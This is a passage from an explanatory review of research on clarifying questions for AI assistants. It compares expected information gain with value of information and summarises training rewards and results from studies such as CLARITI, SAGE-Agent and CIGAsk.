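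They also studied answerability, counting a question as answerable if the full version of a report contains the answer and the shortened version doesn't. Users can usually share a stack trace, the list of function calls at the moment a program crashed, but they are less likely to know the order in which a web framework runs its internal components. As the number of questions grew, success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell.

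The reward for a set of questions is

r = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer. Diversity is the share that don't resemble other questions, including those about other reports, which discourages stock questions. Answerability is the share that the full report can answer, and relevance weights each question by the importance of the type of information it asks for. If more than half the questions are redundant, or more than half are too similar, the set earns nothing for the later parts of the reward. The researchers didn't reward the coding agent's success directly because that would have required running the agent for up to 30 steps on every set of questions.

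EIG would cover redundancy and answerability without separate rules. If the answer is already known, or if nobody can give one, the reply is the same under every hypothesis and the gain is zero. If only half of all users can answer a question that splits the eight objects evenly, and the rest say they don't know, the question gains 0.5 bits instead of 1. A question with a 2–6 split that everyone can answer is better, at 0.81 bits. This works only if the likelihood includes "I don't know" as a possible answer. EIG has no counterpart to the relevance score, because it counts every bit equally, whether or not it helps fix the bug.

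The trained model, CLARITI, is a version of Qwen3-8B. It first learned from 3,000 examples and then trained with GRPO on 1,000 other reports, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. It asks all its questions before the coding agent starts. The table shows the results on 250 shortened reports, with a simulated user answering from the full reports.

| Source of the questions | Reports solved | Answerable questions | Questions per report |
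|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B after learning from examples | 24.2% | 38% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 34% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 39% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 34% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 37% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 37% | 3.0 |
| Full report, no questions | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI closed three quarters of the gap between the shortened and the full reports. This improvement is more than three standard errors, which is much stronger evidence than the clarifier's gain on τ-Bench. CLARITI beat GPT-5 by only three reports out of 250, so the two performed about equally well, but it asked 41% fewer questions. Error information was the subject of 26% of its questions, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

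Without the answerability score, success fell almost to its level when the agent asked nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. The table only partly supports this, because the share of answerable questions can't explain the results on its own. GPT-5 Nano had the same share and solved 29.6%, while the model trained only on examples had a higher share and solved 24.2%.

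CLARITI sometimes asked no questions, as with one report about the plotting library Matplotlib, for which GPT-5 Nano's questions were all redundant and GPT-5's were all unanswerable. The researchers consider this a side effect of penalizing poor questions rather than a learned policy of abstaining.

### Rewarding any hidden fact

*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward for writing tasks. Its data came from DOLOMITES, which is based on 519 task templates from 266 professionals in 25 fields. The model received a task's aim and input material, but not the recommended procedure or required format. It could ask a simulated user up to five questions, and GPT-4o then wrote the final text.

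The simulated user received the hidden material as a numbered list of sentences and named the ones it would use to answer each question. A question earned a reward of 1 if the user named at least one sentence and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on this reward with PPO, a reinforcement learning method.

A judge model scored each text by the share of required items it contained. The average score was 0.65 with the trained model's questions, compared with 0.50 for the untrained Qwen model and 0.51 for GPT-4o. Fine-tuning Qwen on artificial example conversations lowered its score to 0.46. Training with the reward raised the score from 0.45 to 0.71 in the humanities and from 0.65 to 0.83 in social science, but only from 0.48 to 0.53 in technology.

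Three people with graduate-level backgrounds also compared 30 pairs of outputs from the trained model and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of comparisons and o3-mini's in 20%, with 18% ties. For outlines of the final text, the figures were 50%, 22% and 28%. The annotators judged how useful each question would be in a brainstorming session without answering it themselves, so they may have favored thought-provoking questions over ones a user could easily answer.

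The reward is the same for every hidden sentence, so asking about a trivial detail earns as much as asking about the main requirement. A second question about the same sentence earns another point, because the rule still counts sentences that earlier answers have revealed. EIG would be zero for the repeated question. Broad questions score well because they are likely to touch on at least one hidden sentence, and no question can lose points.

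The published example suggests that the model learned to ask users for the solution they wanted from it. A teacher wants a plan for teaching maths to six- and seven-year-olds, and the trained model asks, "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework" that adapts to the students. Most teachers would expect the assistant to answer that. The simulated user could answer because it had been given the recommended procedure. Unlike Deng and colleagues' strict customer, it had not been told to refuse vague questions.

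### A known goal and a user who can answer

Computing EIG requires a list of possible goals, but not knowing which one is true. Nobody can list every possible bug report or business plan, so these studies instead score questions against a single known original. That original is available only in training, so in use the model has to infer what is likely to be missing from the request alone.

This restricts training to tasks for which someone has already written a full request, and it rewards only questions about facts that the writer knew and considered worth including. Real users also leave out things they have never thought about, and a question that made them think about one would earn nothing. Deng and colleagues' reward also counts every fragment of the goal equally, so recovering a customer's postcode can earn as much as finding out which shoes they want. Vijayvargiya and colleagues'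 relevance weights address this problem, but estimating them required running the coding agent on hundreds of reports.

The simulated users also know every hidden fact, and their answers always reach the model intact. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested incomplete answers by replacing random sentences in a simulated user's replies with "[inaudible]", while leaving the user's knowledge and goals unchanged. With about 40% of sentences missing, the success rate of a 4B agent trained on complete replies fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on τ²-Bench, and from 85.5% to 74.6% on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

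The 4B agent trained with incomplete replies reached 39.2% and 74.8% under the same conditions, no better than the agent trained on complete replies. InfoPO, which rewards replies that change the agent's next action, reached 77.9% on ToolWOZ. Its three-point lead is smaller than the 6.1-point spread that Bao and colleagues saw across three training runs with identical settings.

Asking more often didn't help either. When Bao and colleagues told the agent that replies might be incomplete, it asked for missing details five times as often, but its success rate changed by less than two points. They also went back to 150 places in ToolWOZ conversations where a needed detail seemed to have been lost. Restoring the full reply raised the success rate by 11 points. Having the agent ask the user once, at the right moment, to repeat the reply recovered 41% of that gain, while asking whenever anything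 was missing recovered only 12%. The agent's main difficulty was working out which missing details the task still needed.

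## When a question is worth its cost

EIG measures how much an answer would reveal, even when the answer would not change what the assistant does, so an assistant can't use it to decide whether a missing detail is worth asking about. EIG is also never negative, so it never gives silence a higher score than asking. To decide whether to ask, an assistant has to compare how much the answer would help with the burden the question puts on the user.

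### Bits and points

Suppose a colleague asks an assistant to print the agenda for a meeting next week. There are eight meetings, all with the same agenda, and the colleague is equally likely to mean any of them. Asking which one the colleague means would gain 3 bits, as much as identifying the target in the eight-object game. But the assistant would print the same page whatever the answer, so the question has no value for this task.

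Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the manager who wants the Q1 sales figures means the calendar quarter. Summarizing the right quarter earns one point, and summarizing the wrong one earns nothing. An assistant that guesses earns 0.9 points on average, and one that asks earns 1 point minus the cost of the question. The question's expected information gain is 0.47 bits, and it is worth asking if it costs less than 0.1 points.

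Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete an old project folder, and there is a 1% chance that the assistant has picked the wrong one. Deleting the wrong folder loses 100 points, so deleting without asking loses 1 point on average. The question "Do you mean this one?" has an expected information gain of only 0.08 bits, but it is worth asking if the penalty for asking is at most 1 point.

| Request | EIG | Value of the answer | Value per bit |
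|---|---|---|---|
| Print the agenda | 3 bits | 0 points | 0 |
| Summarize Q1 | 0.47 bits | 0.1 points | 0.21 |
| Delete the folder | 0.08 bits | 1 point | 12.4 |

Kobalczyk and colleagues subtract a fixed number of bits from the EIG in their score, which can't sort these requests correctly. A deduction large enough to prevent the question about the agenda would also prevent the other two, which gain far fewer bits. With a penalty of 0.05 points instead, the assistant correctly asks about the quarter and the folder and prints the agenda without asking.

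### The value of information

The value of information (VoI) expresses this comparison in general terms. For a question x with possible answers y,

VoI(x) = average over y of (best expected payoff after y) − best expected payoff now

The best expected payoff is the highest average payoff of any available action under the current belief. The assistant should ask the question with the largest VoI(x) − cost(x) if that difference is positive, and otherwise act. It repeats this comparison after each answer.

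VoI is never negative either, since the assistant can always ignore an answer. But unlike EIG, it is zero whenever the same action remains best after every possible answer. The two are equal in the special case where the payoff is the logarithm of the probability the assistant assigns to the truth. EIG is therefore the value of information for someone who only wants accurate beliefs, as Lindley's experimenters did.

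Unreliable answers can reduce a question's value to zero while its EIG stays positive. Suppose the manager's reply about Q1 is right only 90% of the time. If the reply points to the financial quarter, the two readings become equally likely, so the assistant does no better by switching. If it points to the calendar quarter, the assistant does what it would have done anyway. The reply therefore doesn't improve the assistant's choice, although the question's EIG is 0.21 bits.

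A question is also worth less when the assistant has a safe alternative that causes little inconvenience. If it can move the folder to a recycle bin, at an inconvenience of 0.2 points whichever folder the user meant, it no longer needs to risk the 100-point loss. The question is then worth 0.2 points instead of 1.

The stopping rule has the same weakness as a myopic questioner if it considers only one question at a time. In the eight-object game, suppose naming the target earns one point and each question deducts 0.2 points. A four-four split raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/8 to 1/4, which adds 0.125 points to the expected score, less than the deduction. An assistant that looks one step ahead would therefore guess at once and earn 0.125 points on average. Asking three questions guarantees a correct guess and earns 0.4 points after deductions. Each of the three gains 1 bit, but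 they add 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 points before deductions. The assistant should therefore stop only when no series of further questions would raise its expected score after deductions.

Many systems use a simpler rule and ask whenever the model's confidence is below some threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, object that such thresholds need tuning for each task and ignore the stakes. With a threshold of 95%, the assistant in the two examples above would ask about the quarter but delete the folder without asking, although the question about the folder is ten times as valuable. Their method computes the value of each question during the conversation and compares it with the effort it requires from the user. In twenty questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility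 when questions required a lot of effort.

This depends on the assistant knowing how uncertain it is. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), which studies how agents should spend effort on gathering information, argues that well-calibrated starting probabilities are essential to such decisions. If the assistant is 99% sure about the quarter but right only 90% of the time, it values the question at 0.01 points instead of 0.1. With a penalty of 0.05 points for asking, it would wrongly stay silent.

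### Ranking questions on help forums

Rao and Daumé III (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied the idea to language. They used three StackExchange technical help forums, where people often reply to a post by asking for more detail. In one post, a user asked for help with environment variables on Ubuntu, an operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question to ask. Asking about the make of the wifi card is unlikely to help, and asking whether the user runs one exact version on one exact kind of processor will probably get a "no" that helps little.

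The researchers collected 77,097 posts, each with the first clarifying question it received and the author's answer. For a new post, their program finds the ten most similar posts and takes the questions asked there as candidates. It scores each one by

value(question) = Σ P(answer | post, question) × U(post + answer)

where the sum runs over the answers those ten posts received and U measures how complete the post would be with the answer added. Two neural networks, trained together, estimate the probability and U.

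The formula leaves out the usefulness of the post as it stands, which VoI would subtract. This term is the same for every question, so omitting it doesn't change the ranking, but without it the score can't be used to tell whether any of the questions is worth asking. Li and colleagues make a similar point about this line of work, including methods that use EIG, in their paper on CIGAsk, which adds a separate bonus for asking about ambiguous requests.

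Two of ten experts judged the candidate questions for each of 500 posts. They rarely agreed on the single best question, with a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They agreed much better on which questions were acceptable (0.58). For 27.7% of posts, the program's top choice was a question that at least one expert had called best. The figure was 17.5% for a random choice and 25.2% for a similar-sized network that saw the same posts, questions and answers but didn't compute an expected value.

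The 2.5-point gap is about a dozen posts, and it may not reflect a better estimate of usefulness. Each post always appeared among its own ten "similar" posts, so its original question was always a candidate. When Rao and Daumé III removed that question, the neural models no longer differed significantly. They also trained U to output 1 for the real exchange and 0 for the rest. U therefore measures how much a question and answer resemble the real exchange, and the researchers never checked whether the answer led to a solution.

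### Missing details in a tool call

A payoff is easier to define when an assistant acts by calling software tools, because each tool has a fixed list of parameters and a call is either right or wrong. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a system called SAGE-Agent. In one example, a user says "call Alex from work". The contacts include two people called Alex, so a system that uses only the wording would ask which one. But only one has a work number, so the question has no value.

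SAGE-Agent has a language model propose possible tool calls and mark the missing parameters. A parameter with a known value counts as 1, and a missing one with n possible values counts as 1/n. The product over all the parameters is the call's certainty. If the cabin class is the only thing missing from a flight booking and there are three classes, the certainty is 1/3. The value of a question is

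value(q) = expected certainty of the best call after the answer − certainty of the best call now

Each question's score is its value of information (VoI), with one point for a correct tool call and none for a wrong one. The agent subtracts 0.5 from the score for each earlier question about the same parameter. It makes the call if the best remaining score is less than a tenth of its certainty in the best candidate call, or if that certainty has passed a set level.

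Under the one-tenth rule, an assistant with two candidate calls and a reliable answer available asks only when the likelier call has a probability below 91%. The threshold is the same for renaming a file and for selling shares, even though the researchers' tests include stock trading. In the folder example, an assistant following this rule would delete the folder without asking.

Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, a benchmark of several hundred requests about documents, vehicles, stocks, travel and files. Some requests lack details, some are complete, and others are impossible to carry out. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and makes follow-up requests. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the agent. ReAct is a common design in which the agent alternates reasoning with tool calls.

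| Method | Correct calls, ambiguous | Questions | Correct calls, complete | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with the option to ask | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% | 3.42 | 67.0% | 2.94 |
| ReAct with tool descriptions in the prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

Active Task Disambiguation, which chooses questions by how evenly they split the possible solutions, asked the most questions, even about complete requests. SAGE-Agent leads the next best method by 4 points in correct calls on ambiguous requests, or about 1.8 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. The reduction in questions is far too large to be due to chance.

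SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request already contained everything it needed, only 0.31 fewer than when details were missing. The researchers describe this as approaching the ideal of zero. One possible reason for the extra questions is that the cost term penalizes repeated questions about a parameter but not the first one, so it doesn't account for the user's time. Raising the cost weight from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of questions by 18% to 27% and changed the other results by less than 3%. Another possible reason is that the certainty formula treats all values of a missing parameter as equally likely. If 90% of travellers fly economy, asking about the cabin class is worth 0.1 points, but SAGE-Agent scores it at 0.67.

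The researchers also used certainty to weight a training reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on When2Call, a dataset in which the right response is to call a tool, ask a question, decline or answer directly. They multiplied the reward for a tool call by the certainty of the best call, and the reward for a question by one minus that certainty. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2%, compared with 55.0% after training on the unweighted reward. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 62.9%, compared with 45.1% on the unweighted reward.

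These gains come from a test in which the model responds to the request. When the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the four kinds of response, the weighted reward did slightly worse than the unweighted one for both models. They also report only the best of three training runs. The weighting is a reasonable way to discourage questions when the request is already clear, but it includes no separate penalty for asking, and its break-even point is always 50% certainty.

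### A model that reads the price

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the price in the prompt. Their assistant can answer directly, list answers for several possible meanings, or ask a question first. Its reward is

R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the final answer)

with accuracy measured from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the right answer. The prompt states α and β, which change from one conversation to the next. If a question raises expected accuracy by more than α points, it is worth asking, which is the VoI rule.

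Suppose that either asking or listing two answers would raise expected accuracy by 15 points, and that the list adds ten words. If α is 2 and β is 0.7, the penalty is 2 points for the question and 7 for the extra words, so the assistant should ask. If α is 20 and β is 0.1, it should list both answers, for a penalty of 1 point. If α is 20 and β is 5, both penalties exceed the 15-point gain, so it should guess. A driver who can't read a long reply and a person at a desk who dislikes being interrupted would have different values of α and β.

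The training uses Gemma 2 9B as both the assistant and the simulated user. For each question in the training data, the model generates 192 conversations between the two, with varying penalties for asking questions. The training process then averages the reward of each sequence of actions, such as "ask, then answer", over all the meanings the question could have. It trains the assistant on the best conversations that follow the sequence with the highest average. Averaging over meanings keeps lucky guesses out of the training data. STaR-GATE picks the best of ten conversations, which doesn't filter out lucky guesses.

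The tests used AmbigQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents. One AmbigQA question is about how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, without specifying the men's or women's team. The table shows how often three models asked a question on AmbigQA at each price. Both Gemini models had the prices in the prompt but no special training.

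| Price of a question (α) | Trained Gemma 2 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.8% | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 42.7% | 34.2% | 29.8% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 49.6% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as questions became more expensive. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, but its behavior changed much less than the trained model's. The trained model also adjusted sensibly to prices that hadn't appeared in training. Before training, Gemma earned −34.5 on ambiguous AmbigQA questions with the prices in its prompt, because it asked and listed too much. It earned 1.3 when the researchers made it answer every question directly, and the trained version earned 6.6.

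The trained model was less accurate about individual requests than about the overall rate. On PACIFIC, when the penalty for asking rose from 0 to 20, it made 62% of the changes it should have made, and 58% of the changes it did make were right. On AmbigQA, the figures were 45% and 49%. Averaged over all penalties, it asked for clarification on 43% of the ambiguous PACIFIC requests and 21% of the clear ones. Some of the questions about clear requests are consistent with the reward, because asking carries no penalty when α is 0.

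The value of a question also depends on what the assistant can do with the user's reply. When the researchers forced untrained Gemma to ask about every ambiguous question, accuracy rose by 10.5 points on PACIFIC but only 2 points on AmbigQA. On PACIFIC, the assistant can look up the answer in a document once the user has clarified the question. On AmbigQA, it has to answer from memory, which a 9B model often can't do correctly. A question could have the same EIG about the user's meaning in both cases.

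The training treats all meanings as equally likely, as SAGE-Agent does. If most people who ask about Louisville's championships mean the men's team, the reward undervalues guessing, and the model learns to ask too often. The assistant could ask at most one question per conversation, so the experiment didn't test when to stop asking.

### What the cost should include

Berant and colleagues count questions and words as part of the burden of asking, and Suri and colleagues count repetition. *Calibrate-Then-Act* also mentions delay and the resources an agent uses. Delay depends on whether the user is there. A question takes a few seconds of a user's time in a live chat, but an agent that stops to ask overnight may lose hours, so it has more reason to guess or to continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

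Berant and colleagues supply the penalty for asking a question as an input and leave it to future work to infer it from a user's behaviour. A developer who sets one penalty for everybody will annoy some users with too many questions and leave others with wrong guesses. The penalty also has to be in the same units as the payoff, which is easy when a benchmark scores accuracy from 0 to 100 and hard when a wrong answer means a missed flight.

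A question can also change how people treat the answer that follows it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people recruited through Prolific. Each person made three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. Half got a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. To control the errors, the study used recommendation paragraphs that language models had written in advance and two researchers had checked. Each participant received one correct recommendation and two that each broke a requirement stated in the task.

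In one task, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone do it. A flawed recommendation matched the participant's choice but was for a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Time spent evaluating it | 81 s | 60 s |
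| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Pointed out the error in a follow-up request | 38% | 30% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the last. People who had answered questions were more satisfied, felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check, though they didn't report more trust in it. Good questions should produce some of the extra acceptance, because the recommendations now matched people's preferences and fewer people asked for changes for that reason. But acceptance rose almost as much for flawed recommendations as for correct ones, so the questions made people more accepting without making them noticeably better at telling the two apart.

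The effect was concentrated in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered. People accepted 60% of the flawed recommendations when the error was in one of those parts and 43% when it was elsewhere, which is close to the 39% in the group without questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treated a topic as settled once the assistant had asked about it. People may also have looked less closely at a paragraph because it reflected their own choice, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

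The cost of a question should include this. Suppose one recommendation in ten contains an error, and the user loses 5 points by accepting an error. If asking first makes people accept 13 percentage points more of the flawed recommendations, it adds 0.065 points to the question's cost. In the Q1 example, where the answer is worth 0.1 points, that would leave only 0.035 points for the user's time. However, participants spent about 46 seconds less on each recommendation, not counting the time they took to answer the questions.

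The size of the effect outside the experiment is uncertain. Participants didn't have to live with their decisions, and people may check more carefully when their own money is at stake. The errors all violated stated requirements. In a pilot study with 21 people, six noticed an error of this kind and only one noticed a factual error, so people may miss factual errors whether or not the assistant asks questions. Zheng and colleagues recommend that systems run extra checks on the parts of an answer they have asked about. None of the training rewards described so far accounts for this effect, because they score the question or the finished task, not how carefully a person reads the result.

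## Training when to ask and what to ask separately: CIGAsk

Berant and colleagues train the model with a single reward, accuracy minus a penalty for asking, from which it must learn both whether to ask and what to ask. In CIGAsk, Li, Wu and Meng reward the two decisions separately. One reward scores how much the user's reply helped, and the other encourages or penalizes the decision to ask, regardless of the question. This let them remove one reward and retrain to test whether a model that has learned to ask good questions also asks them when they are needed.

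The main tests used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents that Berant and colleagues also used. In one example, a user wants to know the operating loss carryforward, and the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, but the user only rephrased the request, and the model answered 131,028, which combines the two years. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was the end of 2019, and gave the right figure, 73,260.

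### Scoring the reply and scoring the choice

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on about 1,300 example conversations, then ran up to 300 steps of GRPO with five attempts at each request. In each attempt, the model can ask up to three questions before it answers. GPT-4o plays the user and knows the intended meaning. It is told to answer only what the model asks and to push back on vague questions, much like Deng and colleagues' strict customer.

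An attempt earns between 0 and 1 for the word overlap between its answer and the right one. Each question also earns 0.3 times its information gain:

gain = log p₀(y\* | conversation with the reply) − log p₀(y\* | same conversation without the reply)

Here y\* is the right answer and p₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model. This is realized information gain. The program limits it to between −0.5 and 2 nats, so a question scores between −0.15 and 0.6 points. Suppose the frozen model gives the right figure a probability of 40% without the reply and 90% with a reply that names the year. The gain is 0.81 nats, and the question earns 0.24 points. If the reply only repeats the request, the probability stays at about 40% and the question earns almost nothing.

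Both versions of the conversation include the question, but only one includes the reply. A question therefore gets no reward for making the right answer more probable just by mentioning it, whereas ΔBelief-RL may reward this. The scoring model also stays fixed, unlike in IGPO and InfoPO.

The other reward, the ambiguity bonus, depends only on whether the model asked and whether the dataset's annotators had labelled the request ambiguous. With ρ set to 0.3, it is:

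| | The model asks | The model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +ρ | −ρ |
| Clear request | −ρ | 0 |

The model never receives the labels, in training or in use, so it has to judge from the request and the document whether a question is likely to be worth asking.

### Why the bonus favours asking above one third

Let q be the probability, given what the model can see, that the request is ambiguous. Counting only the bonus, the two choices earn on average

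asking: qρ − (1 − q)ρ = (2q − 1)ρ

answering directly: −qρ

Asking is better when 2q − 1 > −q, or q > 1/3, regardless of the size of ρ. The threshold is below one half because answering an ambiguous request directly earns 0.6 points less than asking, while asking about a clear request earns only 0.3 points less than answering. If a direct answer to a clear request earned +ρ instead of zero, the threshold would be one half.

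Answer quality also matters. Suppose asking raises the answer score by 0.3 on ambiguous requests and leaves it unchanged on clear ones. Asking then gains 0.9 points on an ambiguous request and still loses 0.3 on a clear one, so asking is better on average when q exceeds one quarter.

GRPO pushes the threshold back up because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose two of five attempts ask and all five answers are equally good. On an ambiguous request, the attempts that ask get an adjusted score of +1.22 and the others get −0.82. On a clear request, the scores are −1.22 and +0.82. The difference between 0.6 and 0.3 has disappeared, so the threshold is one half again. When the answers vary in quality, part of the difference survives. One third is therefore the threshold implied by the reward, and a model trained on that reward may settle somewhat higher or lower.

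Only 16% of the PACIFIC requests are ambiguous. A model that couldn't tell which ones were ambiguous would do best by never asking, so a high ask rate on those requests means the model has learned to recognize them. On AmbigNQ, a set of general knowledge questions that Li and colleagues also used, 79% are ambiguous, so a model could earn most of the bonus by always asking. The main results include ask rates only for PACIFIC.

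The information reward hardly affects the choice to ask, because the training program adjusts it separately. Within each group, the program subtracts the average of the nonzero information rewards from each of them, then divides by their standard deviation. If three attempts ask and earn 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15, the adjusted scores are about +1.2, 0 and −1.2. The adjusted scores always sum to zero, so they encourage better questions without encouraging questions in general. If only one attempt in a group asks, and it asks a single question, its adjusted score is zero.

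### Removing one reward at a time

Li and colleagues trained the 7B model four times: with both rewards, with each one alone, and with neither. All four versions were still rewarded for the final answer. The answer scores below measure word overlap from 0 to 100 over 1,952 requests.

| Rewards | Asked, ambiguous requests | Asked, clear requests | Answer score | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
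| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 | 65.7 |
| Information reward only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 | 73.3 |
| Ambiguity bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 | 76.8 |

The model trained on the information reward alone seems to have asked better questions, judging by the last column, but it still answered five out of six ambiguous requests without asking. Learning to ask better questions therefore did little to teach it when to ask. Training with the bonus alone raised the ask rate on ambiguous requests from 8.7% to 76.3%.

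Part of this result follows from the design. Since the adjusted information rewards sum to zero, they can raise the ask rate only indirectly, by making questions useful enough that asking improves the final answer. This indirect effect probably explains the rise from 8.7% to 17.1%. A reward that compared asking each question with not asking, as Deng and colleagues' does, might have transferred better. The fine-tuned model also asked no questions on PACIFIC before reinforcement learning, so the rewards had little asking to reinforce.

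The last column covers only the requests that each version chose to ask about, so the rows describe different requests. If 16% of the 1,952 requests are ambiguous, the version with neither reward asked about roughly 85 requests and the one with both asked about 700. It is fairer to compare the two versions that asked often, where the information reward raised the answer score after asking from 70.0 to 76.8. The difference was much larger with the 3B model, where a version with the bonus but no information reward asked roughly as often as the full version, but its answers after asking scored close to zero.

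Learning to ask better questions didn't make the model much better at telling which requests needed one. Adding the information reward to the bonus raised the ask rate by 11 points on ambiguous requests and by 9 points on clear ones, so the gap between the two rates grew only from 59.6 to 61.3 points. Because clear requests are far more common, about 60% of the full version's questions went to users whose request was already clear.

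The bonus, however, improved the questions themselves. Without it, about twice as large a share of the questions failed, often because the model wrote the user's reply itself instead of waiting for it, or restated the request without asking anything. The failure rate may have been higher because a model that seldom asks gets little practice. The two abilities are thus partly connected, but rewarding the choice to ask improved the questions more than rewarding the questions improved the choice to ask.

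### A frozen scorer and a changing one

To test whether freezing the scorer matters, Li and colleagues repeated the training but used the current model to compute the information gain. They kept everything else the same, including the ambiguity bonus.

| Source of the information reward | Asked, ambiguous requests | Asked, clear requests | Answer score | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
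| Frozen model | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Model being trained | 23.3% | 9.8% | 60.7 | 35.9 |
| No information reward | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 | 70.0 |

The changing scorer did worse than having no information reward, and it undid most of the bonus's effect on the ask rate. This is the most direct evidence so far that the choice of scorer matters.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the score changing with each update. The training rewards only partly fit this explanation. If the model had learned to inflate its own score, its reward should have risen while its answers got worse. But its average reward rose only from 0.47 early in training to 0.53 late in training, while the reward with the frozen scorer rose from 0.62 to 0.78. The changing score may have been a poor measure of which questions helped, or the failure may have been one bad run. IGPO's models improved with a changing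 scorer.

### Two sets of unseen questions

A model rewarded for asking might ask for clarification too often. Li and colleagues checked this with 500 questions each from TriviaQA and NQ Open, two general knowledge datasets not used in training. The 7B model asked for clarification on 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of the NQ Open ones. When made to answer directly, it scored 56.2 on TriviaQA and 25.9 on NQ Open, slightly above the original Qwen model's 54.0 and 25.1, so the training hadn't damaged its general knowledge.

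The low rates rule out indiscriminate asking, but they don't show that the model asked for clarification on the right questions, because neither dataset has labels for ambiguity. The rate on NQ Open may well be too low. AmbigNQ comes from the same collection of search questions, and annotators found most of its questions ambiguous. The proportion in NQ Open may be smaller, but if it is even a quarter, the model asked about fewer than half of the ambiguous ones. Some of the model's clarifying questions were clearly sensible. When a user asked who had won the Oscar for best director "this month", it asked which year they meant.

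### How much one training run can show

Each CIGAsk result comes from a single training run. The tests of the bonus size, ρ, give some idea of how much the results can vary. With ρ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the answer scores were 70.2, 79.5 and 70.3, and the ask rates on ambiguous requests were 68.1%, 87.3% and 78.9%. A larger bonus should encourage more asking, so the lower ask rate at 0.5 is odd and may be chance. The full method at 0.1 or 0.5 also scored lower than either version with one reward removed. Li and colleagues chose 0.3 because it did best on the same 1,952 requests they use for their main results, which makes those results look somewhat better than they should.

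The five- or six-point differences in answer score between the versions are therefore uncertain. The bonus's effect on the ask rate is much more certain, because all three bonus sizes gave rates several times higher than the 17.1% without a bonus.

The rate of unnecessary questions also varied when Li and colleagues applied the same method to two other models of similar size. Gemma 2 9B asked a question for 81.3% of the ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of the clear ones, and Zephyr 7B did so for 71.2% and 4.4%. The reward therefore doesn't always lead to a rate as high as Qwen's 26.0%. Li and colleagues haven't tested the method on models larger than 9B. Current assistants are far more capable and may need less training to recognize an ambiguous request.

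The results also depend on the simulated user. A 7B Qwen model in that role gave results close to those with GPT-4o. With a 3B model, the answer score after asking fell from 76.8 to 53.6, and the ask rate on ambiguous requests fell from 87.3% to 46.2%. The researchers checked eight of the 3B model's replies by hand, and only one matched the user's intended meaning. In one case, the questioner asked which period the user meant, and the simulated user answered fiscal year 2019 instead of the first to the second quarter. The questioner seems to have learned that asking such a user is often pointless. Real people who answer carelessly could have the same effect, but all the users in these experiments were cooperative language models.

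Finally, the bonus needs an ambiguity label for every training request. Ordinary conversations with an assistant have no such labels, and annotators may not judge ambiguity the way users do. Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from how much the model's answers to a request differ. But the answers could also differ because the request is hard, the problem that Kobalczyk and colleagues described for solutions to programming tasks.

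The labels also don't reflect the stakes, so the bonus treats a request as equally worth clarifying whether a wrong guess would misstate a figure in a chat or in a tax return. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) avoids such labels by applying a fixed penalty for each question and rewarding the final result. In its dialogues, the model has to identify which of several objects a phrase refers to. The model can use each question's EIG when deciding, but EIG isn't part of the reward. It learns from the result of the task when a question was worth the penalty.

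### Training only on incomplete requests

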